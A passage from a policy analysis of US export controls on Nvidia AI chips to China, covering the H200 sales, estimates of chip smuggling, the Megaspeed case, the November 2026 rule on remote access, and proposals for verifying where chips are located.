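But the deliveries stalled. AI Central attributes this to contradictory instructions, with the US requiring the chips to stay in China and Beijing telling companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Brookings reports that by mid-May the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had sold them no chips. Trump said China had declined the chips because it wanted to develop its own.

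By late 2026 opinion in Washington was moving against sales. Emily Harding of CSIS said in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* on 25 November that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips would hold back China's own industry. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in an interview published on 3 December that scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter restrictions more likely, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group described a choice between striking deals with China and enforcing the controls robustly, and thought a middle path more likely than either.

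### What Beijing's resistance does to the argument

Chan and Wang's case assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy the chips they prefer. Since the summer of 2025, the Chinese government has often stopped them from doing so. How much this weakens the argument depends on the government's reasons.

Brookings blames American unreliability. Chinese officials had watched Washington permit the H20, block it and permit it again, so they expected Washington to block the H200 too once Chinese companies relied on it. If that is right, Chan's warning was sound but the remedy came too late. *Ball game's over*, which Chan's institution published but Chan did not write, cites the warning about a "point of no return" and says American chipmakers have now reached it.

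The opposing view is that Beijing would have shut out American chips anyway. A letter in The Wall Street Journal (2025) argued that China's leaders want technology they control, and that Chinese companies use any opening to stockpile foreign chips, as they did with the A800 and H800. One of Brookings' own examples supports this view. In the early 2000s, for reasons unrelated to American export controls, China refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments. It accepted worse service while China UnionPay grew into a serious competitor, and Mastercard processed its first domestic payment only in 2024.

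On the other hand, Beijing let companies buy H20s in large numbers throughout 2024, more than a year after the first broad controls. That changed in 2025, but Washington's reversals and Huawei's improving products came at about the same time, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more.

The American position in China is a little less hopeless than Brookings suggests when it puts the US share of the market at "exactly zero". Chinese companies still own Nvidia chips from earlier years and rent others abroad, so many of their engineers still work with CUDA. Beijing also lets companies use Nvidia chips overseas, which shows that it has not rejected them entirely.

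Calibrated controls would face a different problem if Beijing only partly opened its market. Perry World House calls China's policy a "portfolio approach", in which the government invests in domestic chips while companies keep their access to foreign ones. Beijing could admit enough Nvidia chips to relieve its AI companies and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. It would decide how many chips to take, up to the maximum Washington set, and could choose a number that favored Huawei.

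Chan's testimony of April 2026 shows no change of principle. Chan repeats that the controls have pushed Chinese AI companies towards Huawei and Cambricon, and calls the result "a closed AI development loop that excludes U.S. technology". But Chan does not name the H20 or the H200, or discuss Beijing's limits on purchases, although the H200 had been approved four months earlier. It is therefore unclear from the testimony whether Chan thinks the H200 is the right chip to sell, or whether calibration can still work.

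### Ban the sales, free them or cap total compute?

Supporters of a ban accept that China wants its own chips, but think the US benefits from forcing Chinese companies to use them early. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that the controls made Chinese companies adopt inferior hardware during a critical period for AI. It estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield.

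The Institute for Progress adds that a chip designed for running models may still be used to train them. It says Tencent had put H20s into a data centre where it trained a large model, which probably broke US limits on chips for supercomputers. It also notes that Nvidia is short of supply. Huang expected at least $1 trillion of sales of the company's newest chips through 2027 and still said "we are going to be short". If production for China uses capacity that could serve American customers, the sale narrows the gap between the two countries by adding to China's supply of chips and reducing America's.

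Much of the disagreement with Chan is about how soon the contest in AI will be decided. If the next few years will decide it, denying China compute now is worth a stronger Huawei later. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee said the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports seemed designed for a world where transformative AI arrives within three to five years. Chan expects a longer contest in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as building the best model, which makes Huawei's future strength more important.

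Others would sell more freely than Chan. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, agreed in May that Washington should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but called the loss of the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Brookings argued in August, in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), that access to American chips would weaken China's incentive to develop its own. Both share Chan's worry about China replacing American chips with its own, but are more confident that sales would help. Beijing's refusals have hurt this position most, because Washington cannot make China buy the chips it allows to be sold. When the administration released the H20, Rhodium Group had already warned in *Back to the Future* that keeping China dependent on American technology did not fit Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance.

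A sliding scale comes closest to calibrated controls. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* compares it with a complete ban and the existing thresholds. Washington would regularly update the chip performance it allows, so that American companies keep a place in the Chinese market while the most advanced chips remain banned. This would provide the moving limit that Chan and Wang's principle requires, but the limit would still apply to each chip separately, and a buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them.

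AI Frontiers looks at the total volume of compute sold. Lutnick defended selling Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip to China, but critics reply that American chips are so far ahead that even older ones beat anything China can make. AI Frontiers treats the January 2026 rule as a step towards managing volume, but says that current controls still do not protect the American advantage in compute.

A cap on total compute could partly serve both of Chan's aims. Chinese engineers would keep working with strong Nvidia chips, and so with CUDA, while their companies remained short of computing power. The cap would be hard to set, because a high one would give away much of the American lead, and a low one would lead Chinese companies to fill the gap with Ascend chips.

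## Can the controls be enforced against smuggling and overseas computing?

Chan's written testimony of April 2026 has little on enforcement. Chan lists chip smuggling and "access to overseas compute resources", along with efficient models and distillation, as likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. Chan does not rank these factors or estimate how many chips were involved, and the testimony contains no proposals for tracking chips or checking who rents them.

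Enforcement still matters a great deal to Chan's argument, because calibrated controls can only work if Washington decides roughly how much American computing power reaches China. Smugglers and foreign data centres have supplied a large share of that power outside any limit.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

A smuggler usually buys through a company outside China, which orders servers as if for its own data centre and passes them to brokers who ship them on to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced likely routes through Southeast Asia and university purchases. The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the US restricts.

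Some server orders look implausibly large for the buyer's country. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok firm in the case reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

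By contrast, renting chips in data centres abroad was generally legal until November 2026 if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US government was still studying the practice that August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

### How much has China smuggled?

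The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is in H100-equivalents because the chips range from old A100s to B200s, which are more than twice as fast as an H100.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the scale of the smuggling. For the first, on the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter had been detected, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, on the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and got 700,000.

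There are two other public estimates. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, or 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025.

| H100-equivalents (90% range) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
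| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of dealers, so an error in CNAS's work would affect all three.

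Publicly alleged smuggling cases involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this is a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total supply at the bottom of the range, just over a third at the median and well over half at the top.

The median is also three times the processing power of all the H20s China imported before the 2025 restriction, which equaled about 220,000 H100s. This comparison understates the H20, whose main strength is memory bandwidth. Huawei's 2025 output was probably also smaller than the smuggled supply. McGuire's median case of 400,000 Huawei chips equals about 315,000 H100s if all were 910Cs, while Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s were smuggled that year.

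Trade records provide partial evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such gaps can have innocent causes, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips. They estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, based partly on private data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to clients.

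None of these estimates covers rented chips. Grunewald thinks that smuggling and remote access together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from overseas computing. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly also lent it money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

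Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, shows how hard it is to enforce the controls overseas. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

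Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, according to New York Times reporting cited in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Its ownership had passed to a new Singapore entity four days before the certification, and three weeks before that transfer, the US had barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

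No one has proven that Megaspeed also sent chips into China. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Two unnamed people allege that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China.

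The dispute affects the smuggling estimates because Epoch AI counts the missing Megaspeed chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 40 per cent of all publicly alleged cases. Its model allows for the possibility that none reached China, but if Nvidia's second count is right, the documented evidence for large-scale smuggling depends heavily on the Super Micro case.

On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he probably became aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips were possibly being smuggled into China. In May 2025 he had said publicly that there was no evidence of diversion. He denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and did not tell senators how many it had received. McGuire concludes that the hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, but leaves investigators to determine what the company knew.

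### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies expected the scandal to bring new restrictions and hurried to rent Nvidia capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). BIS imposed new restrictions within days. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force from 19 November, makes two main changes.

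Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

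Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined performance score of 12 million. On the scale BIS has used since 2022, one H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the limit at roughly 760 H200s. Megaspeed imported almost 180 times that many chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. It also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

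The second change targets smuggling. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

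According to its press release, BIS (2026), BIS will have to enforce a rule written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule also makes assertions about the legality of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable, and they could worry data centre operators who believed they had complied with the law.

Some sellers have gone further than the rule requires. They have told cloud companies they will supply no Nvidia chips if any capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

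### Checking where the chips are

Nvidia's trouble in counting Megaspeed's chips shows the limits of in-person inspections. Location verification would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply to a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. A slower reply proves little, because congested networks also cause delays.

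The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would make such a mechanism a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

Knowing a chip's location would not reveal who was using it. A server in Malaysia could pass every location check while a company in Beijing trained a model on it, so enforcing the limits on remote access also requires checking customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a know-your-customer scheme, like banks' identity checks, partly because Washington cannot otherwise know how its rules are being evaded.

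Tracking could also make it harder to sell chips to China legally. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, and a mandatory location-tracking feature would give them another reason to tell companies not to buy the chips.

### What leakage means for Chan's case

The lag of several months that Chan described in April 2026 developed under controls with large holes. If smugglers supplied a third of China's compute, tighter enforcement might have produced a longer lag. The record since 2022 is therefore weaker support for Chan's forecast that the controls are unlikely to stop China's progress.

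Black-market prices support Chan and Wang's view that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market by November 2026. But part of the premium may reflect a general shortage of AI chips.

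According to the Financial Times, more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall once Washington lifted the block. This suggests that legal sales of a weaker chip can draw some customers away from smugglers, which would help calibrated controls work. But dealers' customers most wanted the B200, which calibrated controls would still keep out of China.

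Smuggling and rentals also slow the switch to domestic chips that worries Chan, because they keep Chinese developers working in CUDA. Closing both routes would push more developers towards Huawei's Ascend chips, though a shortage of memory would limit how many chips Huawei could supply at first. Enforcement would probably cut China's compute quickly and strengthen Huawei more slowly, so its value depends on the same disputed question of timing as the decision to sell chips.

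Licensed rentals could ease this conflict, although Chan does not discuss them in his testimony. Chinese engineers would keep using CUDA, and Washington could later cut off their access, which it cannot do once a chip has been sold. The November rule's case-by-case review would allow such rentals if BIS approved some applications.

### How far should enforcement go?

There is a good case for stricter enforcement. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China legally in the eleven months after Washington agreed to allow sales. The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is seven times that, so stopping smugglers could affect China's supply of compute more than decisions about which chips to license.

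McGuire objects to leaving enforcement to companies that profit from the sales. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Suppliers can sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also build data centres there and use them from abroad.

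Congress may go further. McGuire expects that by the end of 2026 it will pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. He also expects it to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machines to China. Scissors and Wong argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, where Chan testified, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

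Stricter enforcement also burdens countries whose cooperation Washington needs. Under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties, and American partners had already protested the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan. Chinese suppliers could benefit from any resentment. Chan told the House committee that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were expanding their AI cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets.

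BIS also probably cannot keep up with companies that change owners on paper in a few days. But each route it closes makes smuggled computing scarcer and more expensive, so enforcement can have an effect without catching every company. Enforcing the existing limits is consistent with Chan's advice to use export controls selectively, because a government can restrict only a few chips and still police those restrictions closely.
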